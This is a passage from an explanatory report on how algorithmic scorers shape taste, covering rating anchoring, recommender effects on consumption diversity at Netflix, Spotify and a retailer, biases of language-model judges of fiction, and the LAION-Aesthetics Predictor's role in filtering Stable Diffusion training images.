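| Answers only | No | 3.30, 3.30, 3.30 | 3.3 |
| Taste | Yes | 3.30, 3.30, 3.30 | 3.3 |
| Taste | No | 3.30, 3.51, 3.66 | 4.0 |

A real scorer's error may shrink more slowly than this. If the scorer displays the average of all the ratings it has collected, the early distorted ones still count, and its error falls from 1.0 to 0.3, then 0.20, then 0.15. A recommender can also spread the error by using distorted ratings of one work to predict ratings of others.

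Anchoring also makes a scorer look more accurate than it is. In the first round, the machine predicts 4.0 stars, which is 1.0 too high, but the average submitted rating is 3.3, so its developers record an error of only 0.7. Adomavicius and colleagues warn of this problem and add that anyone who can manipulate the displayed predictions can raise or lower the ratings people submit.

An average of 3.3 from people who can see the predicted rating could reflect a change in their taste or only in the answers they give. To find out which, researchers would have to hide the prediction and ask the same people again later. Their average would return to about 3.0 if only their answers had changed, and stay at 3.3 or above if their taste had changed.

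## Recommender systems and the diversity of what people consume

A recommender can change what people watch or hear without showing them a rating, because it determines which works they see first. Scoring works separately for each user can spread attention more widely than a single score for everybody would, but some recommenders concentrate attention on works that are already popular.

### From a predicted score to a place on the screen

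A common type of recommender describes each user's tastes and each work's features as two lists of numbers. It multiplies the matching entries, adds up the results to get a score, and sorts the catalogue by score for that user. People pay most attention to the top of the list. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, model this by having each user choose the work with the highest value of

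n^(−0.8) × P,

where n is the work's place in the list and P is how much the user expects to get out of it. The exponent roughly matches how quickly clicks fall off down a real list. A user will then choose the tenth work over the first only if it appeals to her more than six times as much. In a large catalogue many works have similar scores, so a slightly lower score can cost a work most of its audience.

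Netflix had about 7,000 titles in the United States in October 2025. According to *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025), the vast majority of viewing that comes from recommendations starts in the first ten places of the first ten rows of the homepage. Those 100 places have room for less than 2% of the catalogue.

The scores Netflix uses to rank films predict members' behaviour. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), who all worked at Netflix, write in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* that the recommender optimizes for signals such as plays and thumbs-up, which stand in for whether members will keep subscribing. A film can therefore rank first for one member and not be recommended to another, and neither result measures how good the film is.

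Zielnicki and colleagues estimate that recommending a title to an average Netflix user roughly triples the chance that they will watch it. Because Netflix targets its recommendations, the researchers also compared people who received a recommendation with an average user who did not, and split the difference in viewing into three parts. About 51% arose because the recipients were already more inclined to watch the title, 42% because a recommendation had a larger effect on them than on an average user, and 7% from the effect a recommendation would have on an average user. Most of the viewing that the recommender adds therefore comes from finding receptive viewers.

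### How personal recommendations can concentrate sales

To find receptive viewers, a recommender usually relies on what similar people chose. Fleder and Hosanagar (2008), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, showed how this can make popular products more popular. Their simplest model has two products, white and black, and a group of customers with similar tastes. Without recommendations, each customer buys white with probability p. The recommender suggests whichever product the group has bought more often, and customers accept the suggestion with probability r. The chance that the next customer buys white is then

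p(1 − r) + r if white is ahead, and

p(1 − r) if black is ahead.

Suppose p is 0.7 and r is 0.5. In the long run, white gets 85% of sales about 73% of the time and 35% of sales the other 27%. In those remaining cases, black gets ahead early, gains the recommendation and keeps 65% of the market, even though most customers would have chosen white on their own.

In van de Rijt's account of download counts, a false lead shrinks because the crowd's influence weakens along with it, but a recommender that always suggests the leader has the same influence whether the lead is one sale or a thousand. In his example, only 15% of people would choose A on their own. If they accept a recommendation for the leader half the time, A's share falls from its early 95% to 57.5% and stays there.

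Two products and one group of customers are too few to show what happens to variety, so Fleder and Hosanagar also simulated 50 customers and 50 products as points on a map of tastes. Customers preferred products close to their own point but knew about only some products, mostly mainstream ones near the centre. A recommendation made a customer aware of a product and also more likely to buy it.

| What the system recommended | Gini coefficient of sales |
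|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.72 |
| The product most popular with similar customers | 0.81 |
| The same, with a penalty for overall popularity | 0.74 |
| The five bestsellers | 0.85 |
| The product with median sales | 0.61 |
| The product with the lowest sales | 0.45 |

With the popularity penalty, the average customer bought about 1.8 different products instead of 1.7, yet sales became more unequal overall. Customers discovered products that were new to them, but similar customers discovered the same ones. This may be why people say recommendations have broadened their tastes even though sales have become more concentrated. Without the penalty, the average customer's range also shrank, to about 1.5 products.

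The results depended heavily on how persuasive the recommendations were. When they only made customers aware of a product, the standard system raised the Gini coefficient by just 1.4%, and the system with the popularity penalty lowered it by the same amount. Very persuasive recommendations made sales more unequal and led customers to buy products further from their own tastes.

### Two randomized experiments with opposite results

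In *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, Lee and Hosanagar (2017) tested these predictions on the Canadian website of a large retailer. The experiment ran for two weeks in August 2013 and covered 1,138,238 users and 82,290 products, from groceries to films. The retailer randomly chose about a tenth of its visitors to see a panel headed "People who viewed this item also viewed", and another tenth to see one based on purchases. The rest saw no recommendations.

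Both panels made total purchases more concentrated. With the purchase-based panel, the leading product subcategory made up 5.6% of sales, compared with 2.2% in the control group, and the top five made up 14.5%, compared with 10.0%. When the researchers analyzed 16 departments separately, every statistically significant change in overall diversity was a decrease.

The average individual's range did not clearly shrink, although it was hard to measure because most buyers bought only one item in the two weeks. The pattern was clearer for films. Customers who saw the purchase-based panel bought across more genres than the control group, while the top genre's share of sales was 11 percentage points higher. This matches the simulation, but the film data came from fewer than 1,000 buyers.

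Less popular products sold more with the panels than without them, but popular products gained more, so the less popular ones lost market share. A small publisher might welcome such a system even though it makes the market less diverse.

Spotify's experiment with podcasts had almost the opposite result. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues studied 852,937 paying users in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on Spotify. For two weeks in 2019, everyone saw a shelf of ten podcasts near the top of the app's home screen. The control group saw the most popular podcasts among users of the same age group, gender and country. For the treatment group, a neural network chose podcasts that each user was likely to follow, based mainly on the music they had played.

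The personalized shelf increased the number of podcasts played per user by 29%. It also spread listening over more podcasts, lowering the Gini coefficient for the top 1,000 from 0.692 to 0.642. Listeners became less alike, with a 6% rise in a measure of how far each person's mix of categories differed from the average.

Each listener's own range became narrower. The researchers measured it with Shannon entropy,

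−Σ s ln s,

where s is the share of a person's listening that goes to each of 13 categories, such as comedy or true crime. Someone who plays only one category scores 0, and someone who divides her time equally between two scores 0.69. Among people who played at least one podcast, average entropy was 11.5% lower in the personalized group.

That comparison isn't purely causal, because the personalized shelf led 36% more people to try a podcast. The two groups of listeners were therefore different kinds of people, and newcomers who try one podcast have a narrow range. When Holtz and colleagues included everybody and gave people who played nothing a score of 0, entropy was 21% higher in the personalized group. They also estimated the effect on people who would have played a podcast with either shelf. Entropy fell by 0.07 for them too, but this estimate assumes that age, gender and account age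 capture the relevant differences between people. The measure of differences between listeners also leaves out everyone who played nothing. The overall rise in listening and the fall in the Gini coefficient are more reliable findings.

The effects shrank quickly after the experiment ended, and some disappeared. During the experiment, people in the personalized group also listened slightly more narrowly in parts of the app that the experiment didn't change, but this did not last either. The shelf seems to have changed what people played while they could see it, but there was little sign of a lasting change in taste.

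The two experiments probably disagree because their control groups saw different things. Lee and Hosanagar compared recommendations with no recommendations, while Spotify compared personal recommendations with a popularity list. In Fleder and Hosanagar's simulation, the Gini coefficient was 0.72 with no recommendations, 0.81 with a standard recommender and 0.85 with a list of bestsellers. The same recommender could therefore reduce diversity in a shop that had recommended nothing and increase it in one that had promoted bestsellers.

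Holtz and colleagues suggest that the difference could also come from the algorithms, the settings, or the measures, since they measured categories and earlier researchers had measured sales. The choice of measure can't fully explain the difference, because listening on Spotify also became less concentrated when they counted individual podcasts.

### What listening records can show

Spotify's records cover far more people than its podcast experiment, but they are weaker evidence of cause and effect. *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020) analysed about 70 billion plays by more than 100 million users in July 2019. It used 850 million playlists to place songs on a map with 40 dimensions, where songs that often appear on the same playlists are close together. It then measured how similar each user's songs were, on average, to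 the centre of that user's listening. By this measure, someone who plays a funk song and a Gregorian chant has broader taste than someone who plays two Beatles songs.

The researchers compared music that users chose themselves, by searching or from their own collections, with music that Spotify chose for them. Spotify's choices were less varied for the vast majority of users. Users whose listening had become more varied since July 2018 also tended to have shifted from Spotify's choices towards their own.

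This doesn't show that recommendations narrowed anyone's taste. A person might use a personalized playlist when she wants more of the same, and search when she wants something different. The comparison also isn't strictly between people and algorithms, because Anderson and colleagues counted playlists compiled by Spotify's editors as music chosen for the user. They also ran a randomized experiment, but it compared how listeners with broad and narrow tastes respond to recommendations, and found that recommendations worked better on those with narrow tastes.

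Spotify may have a commercial reason to care about variety. Among people who played similar amounts of music, those with the broadest taste were up to 25 percentage points less likely to leave the service within a year. But this may only be because keen music lovers are more likely both to explore and to stay.

Other evidence is mixed. Datta (2017), in *The Impact of Music Streaming on the Similarity of Listening Behavior*, compared pairs of people around the time they joined Spotify and found that their listening became less similar for at least five months. But joining Spotify also gives people access to a vast catalogue, so the recommender may have contributed little to this change. *Follow the guides*, a study of listeners on the streaming service Deezer, found that recommendations from algorithms and from editors could have opposite effects on diversity, depending on the type of listener.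 It also found that popular French radio stations repeated songs more than most Deezer users did, but often played more songs by less popular artists. A listener who leaves radio for streaming might therefore hear a wider variety of songs but fewer obscure musicians.

### Recommenders that learn from choices they caused

All of these studies cover systems that were already running or ran only briefly, so none of them shows how the effects build up as a recommender learns from choices it has influenced. If a system puts a song at the top of the screen and people play it, the next version may count those plays as evidence that people like the song.

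Chaney and colleagues simulated this process with 100 users and ten new works in each round. They compared several recommenders with an ideal one that knew every user's true preferences. These included one based on popularity, one based on the features of each work, and one that used matrix factorization, which uses past choices to learn a short list of numbers describing each user and each work. They measured how similar two users' choices were by dividing the number of works both had consumed by the number at least one of them had consumed. Two users who had each consumed ten works, five of them the same, would score 5/15, or about 0.33.

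When the researchers trained each system only once, similar users became slightly more alike than under the ideal recommender, but the difference then faded. When they retrained the systems every round, the difference kept growing, with no matching gain in how much users got out of their choices. The users who did worst under a system tended to be those it had made most like their neighbours. Among randomly paired users, the popularity system increased similarity most and the feature-based system least.

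Users in the simulation have fixed tastes, so it shows behaviour becoming more uniform without any change in what people like. They also already know, on average, 98% of how much they would value each work, so they have little to learn from recommendations. A real recommender that introduces people to music they had never heard of might benefit them more than the simulated one does. Each user consumes one work per round and never returns to it. New works arrive at a steady rate whatever users choose, so production does not respond to demand.

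The problem may also be partly avoidable. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues adjusted the weight of each past choice to account for the recommender's influence on it. This made users' choices less alike and increased the value users got from them. A developer can do something similar only if the company has recorded what it recommended to each user.

### Better recommenders and the middle of the catalogue

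Recent experiments at Netflix suggest that better recommenders can spread viewing more widely. For 60 days in early 2025, the company kept one group of members on an old version of its recommender while another group received every improvement as engineers released it. Netflix assigned the 8,559,252 members to groups at random, so Aridor, Chou and colleagues could measure the combined effect of the updates, though not the effect of having a recommender at all.

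The updates shifted recommendations and viewing from the most popular 5% of titles mostly to those between the 50th and 95th percentiles of popularity. The bottom half hardly changed. The effective number of titles rose by about 6% for recommendations and 1.2% for plays. The average member also watched 1.2% more distinct titles, so by this simple count, individual diversity rose along with overall diversity. Total viewing time rose by 0.37%. These effects are small because both groups already had a sophisticated recommender.

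The researchers explain the pattern with a model in which the recommender suggests each user's favourite title if it can identify that title, and a hit if it can't. Suppose that half of all users would most enjoy a hit, 40% a moderately popular title and 10% an obscure one. The system identifies the favourites of half of the users in the moderate group and a tenth of those in the obscure group, and recommends a hit to everyone else. An update then raises both rates by ten percentage points.

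| | Share of recommendations before | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 79% | 74% |
| Moderately popular titles | 20% | 24% |
| Obscure titles | 1% | 2% |

Moderately popular titles gain most because more people would like them but haven't found them yet. In practice, recognition probably improves less for obscure titles than in this example, because few people have watched them and the system has little data to learn from.

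Zielnicki and colleagues fitted a model of viewing choices to data from two million Netflix users in the United States, and used it to estimate what would happen if Netflix returned to older recommendation methods. The model predicts that ranking titles by popularity would reduce engagement by 12%, and that using matrix factorization, which Netflix relied on about ten years earlier, would reduce it by 4%. Both would also make viewing much less diverse. Random recommendations would reduce engagement by 16% and barely increase diversity. The researchers tested the model against a randomized experiment that promoted some kinds of title over others. Its predictions of which titles viewers would switch between had a correlation of 0.86 with the experiment's results.

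These results suggest that repeated retraining doesn't inevitably concentrate consumption. Netflix's recommender has learned for years from viewing that it influenced, and its latest updates still spread viewing out. But the old version in the experiment had also learned from such viewing, so comparing the two versions can't show how much narrower viewing had already become.

Older findings may not apply to newer systems. Lee and Hosanagar, for example, tested standard open-source software from 2013, which based its recommendations entirely on what customers had viewed and bought. A recommender's effect on diversity also depends on how similar its customers' tastes are. Aridor, Chou and colleagues cite research by Tucker and Zhang, who found that showing popularity information strengthened the leading products when customers had similar tastes but could help niche products when tastes differed.

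### Works that nobody has chosen yet

Unlike a recommender that relies on other people's choices, one that analyses the work itself can match a new novel by an unknown author to readers. Lee and Hosanagar review earlier studies in which such systems tended to increase overall diversity, but the firm that ran their experiment told them that only two of its several hundred clients with recommenders used one. Zielnicki and colleagues used titles' characteristics and labels written by people to extend their model to titles new to Netflix, but they did this to estimate demand, not to rank titles on the homepage.

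An AI quality rating could help readers find a novel by an obscure writer. Whether it helps obscure writers in general depends on how the score varies between readers. A model that predicts which readers would enjoy each book can recommend different books to different people. If every book gets a single score instead, the highest-scoring unknown books may find an audience, but every reader will see the same ones.

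A language model asked to suggest a book may default to famous titles, much as Netflix's recommender defaults to hits. People write far more about famous books than about obscure ones, so a model that answers from memory has more information about the famous ones. Showing the model what others recommended could strengthen this tendency, since most of the models that Hashemi and colleagues tested followed earlier recommendations more closely than people did. But readers can tell a language model that they want something little known, and a developer can let it search a full catalogue, so its effect on diversity would depend partly on what readers ask for.

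## Language models as judges of fiction

Unlike most recommenders, a language-model judge doesn't depend on earlier readers' choices, so it can score a manuscript that nobody has read. Researchers test these judges by asking people to rate the same texts and comparing the scores. The scores agree only weakly on many qualities readers value in fiction, but readers also disagree with one another, which limits how closely any judge can match them.

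### From a story to a score

To set up a judge, someone writes a prompt that gives the model a role, a quality to assess and a scale. The prompt usually includes a rubric, which defines the quality and explains each point on the scale. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) used Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from Meta. The prompt asked for a whole number from 1 to 5, a justification of up to 30 words and a short excerpt from the story as evidence. A 5 required clear, strong evidence of the quality, and a 3 meant mixed evidence.

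When the researchers asked for scores on eleven qualities at once, the scores came out too alike, as if a good mark for smooth prose had raised the mark for originality. Psychologists call this a halo effect. The researchers avoided it by asking about each quality in a separate conversation, and they ran the whole process three times.

Other judges compare two texts and pick the better one. This needs no rating scale, but the choice can depend on which text comes first, so researchers often vary the order. The verdict on a text can also depend on what it is compared with. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, asked models to compare short Persian literary texts with a reference text. The results changed with the choice of reference and were less reliable overall than ordinary scores.

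Language models choose their words partly at random, so a judge can also give the same text different scores on different runs. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found only 40% consistency when the same judge evaluated the same item three times. Averaging over runs reduces this kind of error. If single scores are typically 0.6 points from their long-run average, the average of nine runs is typically 0.2 points from it. But if a model always scores ornate prose one point too high, the average will also be one point too high.

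### What a rank correlation measures

People and models often use the same scale differently. Readers in the study by Tutone and colleagues gave human-written stories an average of 3.16 for creativity, while Llama gave them 4.90. Researchers therefore often compare only the order in which people and models rank the stories.

One measure, Kendall's tau, checks every pair of stories. If people and the judge put a pairs in the same order and d pairs in opposite orders, then

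τ = (a − d) / (a + d).

Tau is 1 if the two rankings are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Suppose readers rank four stories W, X, Y, Z and the judge ranks them X, W, Y, Z. They agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. A tau of 0.3 means that they agree on 65% of pairs, compared with an average of 50% for random ranking. When stories have tied scores, researchers use a version of tau that adjusts for the ties.

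Another measure, Spearman's rho, is an ordinary correlation calculated from the ranks. It is 0.8 in the same example. Rho is usually larger than tau for the same data, and a tau of 0.23 typically corresponds to a rho of about 0.34.

A judge can rank human-written stories well and still be unfair to human writers. If it gave every machine-written story an extra point, its ranking of the human-written stories would stay the same, but those stories would lose more often in a mixed competition. Researchers need average scores to detect this bias.

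### Eleven qualities of a short story

Tutone and colleagues took 100 human-written stories from WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write fiction from one another's ideas. They added 20 stories from each of five language models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3.2. The 115 raters, who ranged from professors to readers outside universities, gave 441 ratings without knowing who or what had written each story.

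The eleven qualities were authenticity, effectiveness, elaboration, fluency, flexibility, novelty, originality, surprise, usefulness, value and overall creativity. For the human-written stories, the correlation (tau) between Llama's scores and the readers' scores was above 0.30 only for elaboration, at 0.31. It was 0.23 for overall creativity and 0.01 for surprise. The correlations for effectiveness, novelty and usefulness were not statistically significant either.

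Elaboration is probably the easiest of these qualities to detect, because it depends partly on length and detail. Llama's creativity scores followed its elaboration scores more closely than its scores for any other quality, and did not correlate with its surprise scores. Readers' creativity scores correlated with their scores for novelty, originality and surprise. Llama may therefore have given high creativity scores to stories that were merely detailed.

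The researchers also measured how well Llama could predict each story's next words. It tended to give higher originality and novelty scores to text it found easier to predict, which is roughly the opposite of what those words mean. Readers also rated predictable stories slightly higher for effectiveness, perhaps because predictable prose is easier to follow.

The test used one judge, a model released before any of the five models whose stories it scored. It gave nearly every story top marks for creativity, so those scores were of little use for ranking the stories. A stricter rubric or a newer judge might separate them better.

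### How far people agree about fiction

Researchers often measure agreement between people with kappa, which subtracts the agreement they would reach by chance. If two people agree on a share p of cases and would agree on a share c by chance, then

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c).

*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) collects figures from earlier studies on how closely readers agree when they judge writing. In one study, by Chakrabarty and colleagues, three experts from a panel of ten gave each of 48 stories pass-or-fail marks. Their agreement beyond chance, measured by kappa, was 0.39 for structure and pacing, 0.33 for setting and 0.27 for coherence. In another study, readers chose the better of two prose excerpts. Kappa was 0.42 for readers trained in a Master of Fine Arts writing programme, but only 0.08 for lay readers.

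If each excerpt has an equal chance of winning, c is 0.5. Two MFA readers would then agree on about 71% of choices, and two lay readers on about 54%. Even a judge that always picked the majority's favourite would match a given reader at most

(1 + √κ) / 2

of the time. This limit is about 82% for the MFA readers and 64% for the lay readers. A score can predict the majority's choice perfectly and still be wrong for more than a third of lay readers.

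Disagreement among readers also makes low correlations harder to interpret. Tutone and colleagues had an average of only 2.21 ratings per story. If two readers' scores for the same story had a correlation of 0.3, even a judge that perfectly predicted a very large panel's average scores would reach a tau of only about 0.5 against so few readers. By that standard, 0.31 for elaboration is respectable. The 0.01 for surprise could mean that Llama can't recognise a surprising story, or that readers barely agree on what surprises them.

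### Better agreement on single sentences

Some language models agree with human judges almost as closely as human judges agree with each other. For *Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation*, Tourajmehr, Modarres and Yaghoobzadeh (2025) asked two people to score 100 short texts by Persian speakers and 100 single sentences by GPT-3.5. They then used the intraclass correlation to compare the average of the two people's scores with scores from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. This measure is 1 when scores are identical and, unlike a rank correlation, falls if one judge is consistently more generous. The results for the human-written texts were as follows.

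| Quality | Between the two people | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the people's average | GPT-4o and the people's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Fluency | 0.42 | 0.39 | −0.26 |
| Flexibility | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Elaboration | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

Claude agreed with two human raters almost as well as they agreed with each other, but the task was easier than judging a story. The human-written texts averaged about 26 words, and the raters answered specific questions, such as whether a sentence contained a simile or another literary device. The two people had also met beforehand to practise scoring consistently. On the machine-written sentences, Claude's agreement with them was 0.46 to 0.69, compared with 0.69 to 0.78 between the two people.

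In *CLIN*, members of the same team tested seven models as judges, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 200 texts from the same dataset. This time five people rated each text, on qualities including emotion and attractiveness. The table gives Spearman's rho between each model's scores and the people's average scores, averaged over the seven models.

| Quality | Human-written texts | Machine-written texts |
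|---|---|---|
| Originality | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Elaboration | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Fluency | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Creativity | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Emotion | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Attractiveness | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Attractiveness is the closest measure of how much people will like a work, but the models' scores for it were almost unrelated to people's. For elaboration, a count of the different words in a text, excluding common ones such as "the", reached a rho of 0.67 and outperformed the best language model.

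Modarres and colleagues tried several ways to improve the judges. Showing a model examples with human scores didn't help overall. Nor did majority voting among three models, or letting them discuss their scores and revise them. Voting works best when judges make different mistakes. If k judges have errors of equal variance σ² and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

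σ² (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k.

Averaging the ratings of three judges would cut the variance of the error by two-thirds if their errors were unrelated, but by only 13% if the errors had a correlation of 0.8. Publishers using different companies' models could therefore still turn down many of the same books.

Scores also depended on how the prompt was worded. The researchers paraphrased the prompt of the best judge for each quality without changing the criteria. The new scores correlated with the old ones at a rho of 0.64 for originality, but only 0.33 for fluency and 0.36 for elaboration. A publisher could therefore get a rather different shortlist by rewording its instructions.

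Training a judge specifically for creative writing may work better. Modarres and colleagues cite research by Fein and co-workers in which specialised reward models outperformed general-purpose language models. Such a judge would learn the taste of whoever supplied its training data, so its accuracy for other readers would depend on how closely they shared that taste.

*Literary Language Mashup* (2026) tested general-purpose models on very short fiction and short stories. It found a Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement, below 0.66. Researchers commonly treat about 0.67 as the minimum for even tentative conclusions. The study concludes that models can offer an initial view of a text's editorial quality but can't replace human judges.

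### Expert readers, lay readers and models

A judge can't match every reader if groups of readers want different things. Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas (2024), in *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, asked 60 people and 60 language models to write stories of up to five sentences. Each story had to include three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send", and avoid the obvious plot.

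Experts, lay readers and language models rated the stories for creativity from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them. The experts were two graduate psychology students with creative-writing experience, and the lay readers were 96 people recruited online. The models were versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT-4.

The researchers also calculated how much each story differed in meaning from the others written with the same three words, and how many different words it contained. The last two columns of the table give the coefficients from regressions that predict the ratings from these two measures and four others.

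| Judges | Human stories | Machine stories | Difference from other stories | Number of different words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.58 | 2.33 | +0.56 | +0.03 |
| Lay readers | 2.45 | 3.65 | −0.32 | +0.37 |
| Language models | 2.41 | 4.26 | −0.58 | +0.42 |

Experts preferred the human stories by 1.25 points, while lay readers preferred the machine stories by about 1.2 points and language models preferred them by 1.85. The experts' ratings generally matched the automated measures, on which human stories scored higher for novelty, surprise and diversity. Machine stories used longer sentences and more varied vocabulary, but they often repeated one another. The phrase "in the heart of the" appeared 33 times in the machine stories, while the most common five-word phrases in the human stories appeared twice.

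A shortlist based on the models' scores would favor machine stories, while one based on the experts' scores would favor human ones. If the ratings in each group followed a bell curve, a pass mark of 3.5 on the models' scores would admit about 88% of machine stories and 6% of human ones. The same pass mark on the experts' scores would admit about 2% of machine stories and 54% of human ones. The machine stories also covered fewer themes, so the models' shortlist would probably be more uniform.

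The negative coefficient on unusualness may mostly reflect language models' tendency to rate machine prose higher. Human stories were both more unusual and rated lower, and the regressions didn't control for who wrote each story, so they don't prove that the models mark stories down for being unusual. Comparing unusual and conventional stories by the same kind of author would separate the two effects.

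The experts may also have marked down stories they recognised as machine-written. They correctly identified the author as human or machine 94% of the time. Lay readers were right 81% of the time yet gave machine stories higher ratings, so their preference can't be due only to mistaking machines for people. The human stories were by amateurs working to a tight limit, and lay readers might rate professional novelists higher.

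### Preference for machine-written stories

Tutone and colleagues found the same preference in Llama with longer stories and newer writing models. Their human readers rated human and machine stories about equally, with significant differences only in authenticity and elaboration, where the machine stories scored higher. Llama rated the machine stories higher on all eleven qualities. It gave every machine story a perfect 5 on six of them, including originality and creativity.

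Researchers often call this bias self-preference, but Llama had written none of the stories. It may instead favour features common to many language models' prose, such as smoothness and detail. If so, using one company's model to judge another's writing wouldn't remove the bias.

In *Forma mentis networks predict creativity ratings of short texts* (Haim, Fischer and colleagues, 2026), GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each wrote 1,071 stories of a few sentences, then rated their own stories and 997 written by people. Both gave their own stories higher ratings. Neither rated the other's stories, so the results can't show whether each model favours its own style or machine prose in general.

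The bias may depend on the task and the prompt. Lu and colleagues used a language model to score plots for background, logic, development and originality. It gave human plots an average of 2.69 out of 5 and machine plots 2.02. The researchers reported the best-performing of several set-ups, and the human plots included summaries of films the model may already have known. Still, the result shows that a language-model judge doesn't always favour machine writing.

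### The effect of an author label

Judges also respond to information about who wrote a text. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*, tested this with Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles. They had GPT-4 write its own versions of 30 exercises from Barbara Wright's English translation. People and models then chose which version of each exercise better matched the named style.

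Some judges saw no author labels, some saw correct labels and some saw swapped labels. In a second experiment, 14 models judged versions written by the same 14 models. The table gives the share of choices that went to the machine-written version.

| Judges | Correct labels | No labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 556 people | 47.8% | 55.3% | 61.5% |
| 13 models judging GPT-4's versions | 29.8% | 49.4% | 64.1% |
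| 14 models judging all 14 models' versions | 39.9% | 54.5% | 65.7% |

Swapping the labels raised the machine version's share by 13.7 percentage points among people and 34.3 among the 13 models. In the second experiment, the increase was 25.8 points. Each model showed a larger effect than people did, and the pattern remained when the labels read "written by an award-winning AI" and "written by a human". The judges were models available by mid-2025, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek R1.

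The models' explanations changed with their choices. In the Cockney exercise, Wright spelled out the sounds of the accent, while GPT-4 mostly added slang. With correct labels, the models chose GPT-4's version in 9 of 39 runs, and some praised Wright's spelling as authentic. With swapped labels, they chose GPT-4's version in 35 of 39 runs, and some called Wright's a caricature or almost incomprehensible. A plausible explanation from a judge is therefore weak evidence that the text itself determined the score.

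Labels affected judgments even when anyone could check whether a text followed the rule. One exercise had to avoid the letter "e", but GPT-4's version used it nine times. The models chose that version in 29% of runs when it was labelled as machine-written and 64% when it was labelled as human-written. People chose it 39% of the time under the machine label and 18% under the human label, although only about 30 people saw each version of the labels.

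The participants were judging fidelity to a style, and labels might affect judgments of overall quality differently. If the effect also applies to overall quality, a judge could favour machine prose when it has no information about the author and penalise the same prose when the writer admits to using AI, which would give writers a reason to hide their use of AI.

### High marks for ornate nonsense

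A judge that rewards rich vocabulary could give high marks to sentences that mean almost nothing. Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, tested this on OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, according to *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, an AFP report in The Star. He started with three plain sentences about a man who walks down a rainy street and sees a surveillance camera. He then wrote increasingly far-fetched versions, adding references to the body, film-noir atmosphere and technical jargon, and asked the models to rate their literary quality out of 10.

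The models consistently rated the nonsense higher, even with reasoning features switched on. One highly rated passage began "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash". Adding nonsense to an argument could also raise or lower the model's assessment of it. Heilig warned that such biases could pass to later models, because companies increasingly use models to judge other models' output.

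After Heilig published a similar experiment in August 2025, he noticed that GPT had begun to call some of his test phrases a "literary experiment". He suspected that OpenAI had adjusted the model to recognise them. If so, a later model could pass a test using his published phrases and still fail on new ones. GPT-5.4 is the newest judge in any of these studies, so models released after it may behave differently.

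Henry Shevlin of the University of Cambridge, who was not involved in the research, agreed that nonsense can disrupt a model's judgment but doubted that people are very different. The five-sentence story experiment gives his view some support, since its lay readers also gave higher ratings to stories with more varied vocabulary. Those stories made sense, however, so testing his view directly would mean asking people to rate Heilig's sentences.

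A writer who learned which words raised a model's ratings could impress every publisher that used that model. Even if people are just as easy to fool, the same sentence may not fool all of them.

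## The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor and the images that trained Stable Diffusion

When many developers use the same scorer, its biases can spread to everything they build with it. Researchers have traced the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor's scores back to the people who supplied the ratings. There is strong evidence about which images the predictor selects, but weaker evidence about how that selection changed the images Stable Diffusion generates. The evidence doesn't cover audiences' taste.

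Christoph Schuhmann, a German high-school teacher, founded the non-profit LAION in 2021. Its dataset LAION-5B contains links to 5.86 billion web images, with the captions that websites gave them. Many of the images come from online shops and stock-photo agencies, and LAION wanted to pick out the attractive images in the dataset.

### From a picture to a score

The predictor starts from an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that describes a picture. CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match pictures with captions, produces this list and gives similar pictures similar numbers. The predictor scales the list to a length of 1 and computes

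score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇₆₈x₇₆₈,

where the x's are the picture's numbers, and b and the w's are constants learned from human ratings. A published version of the program, IQA-PyTorch's *Source code for pyiqa.archs.laion_aes_arch*, has five layers, but each one only takes weighted sums, so together they amount to this one formula.

Since every embedding has the same length, the score depends only on the angle between the embedding and the list of weights. The score is therefore highest in a single direction, as in the one-user version of Jagadeesan and colleagues' model, where every producer does best by choosing the same direction.

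The ratings ran from 1 to 10, but most predicted scores fall near the middle. *LAION-AESTHETICS* (Schuhmann, 2022) reports how many of the 2.37 billion images with English captions passed each threshold.

| Minimum score | Images | Share of the collection |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 1.2 billion | 51% |
| 5 | 600 million | 25% |
| 6 | 12 million | 0.5% |
| 6.5 | 625,000 | 0.03% |

A small bias in the predictor has a much larger effect at the top of the scale. Suppose it scores every picture in one style half a point too high, and the style's scores would otherwise be distributed like those of other pictures. At a threshold of 5, twice as many pictures in that style pass as would without the bias, because those that should have scored between 4.5 and 5 are now included. At a threshold of 6.5, about 19 times as many pass.

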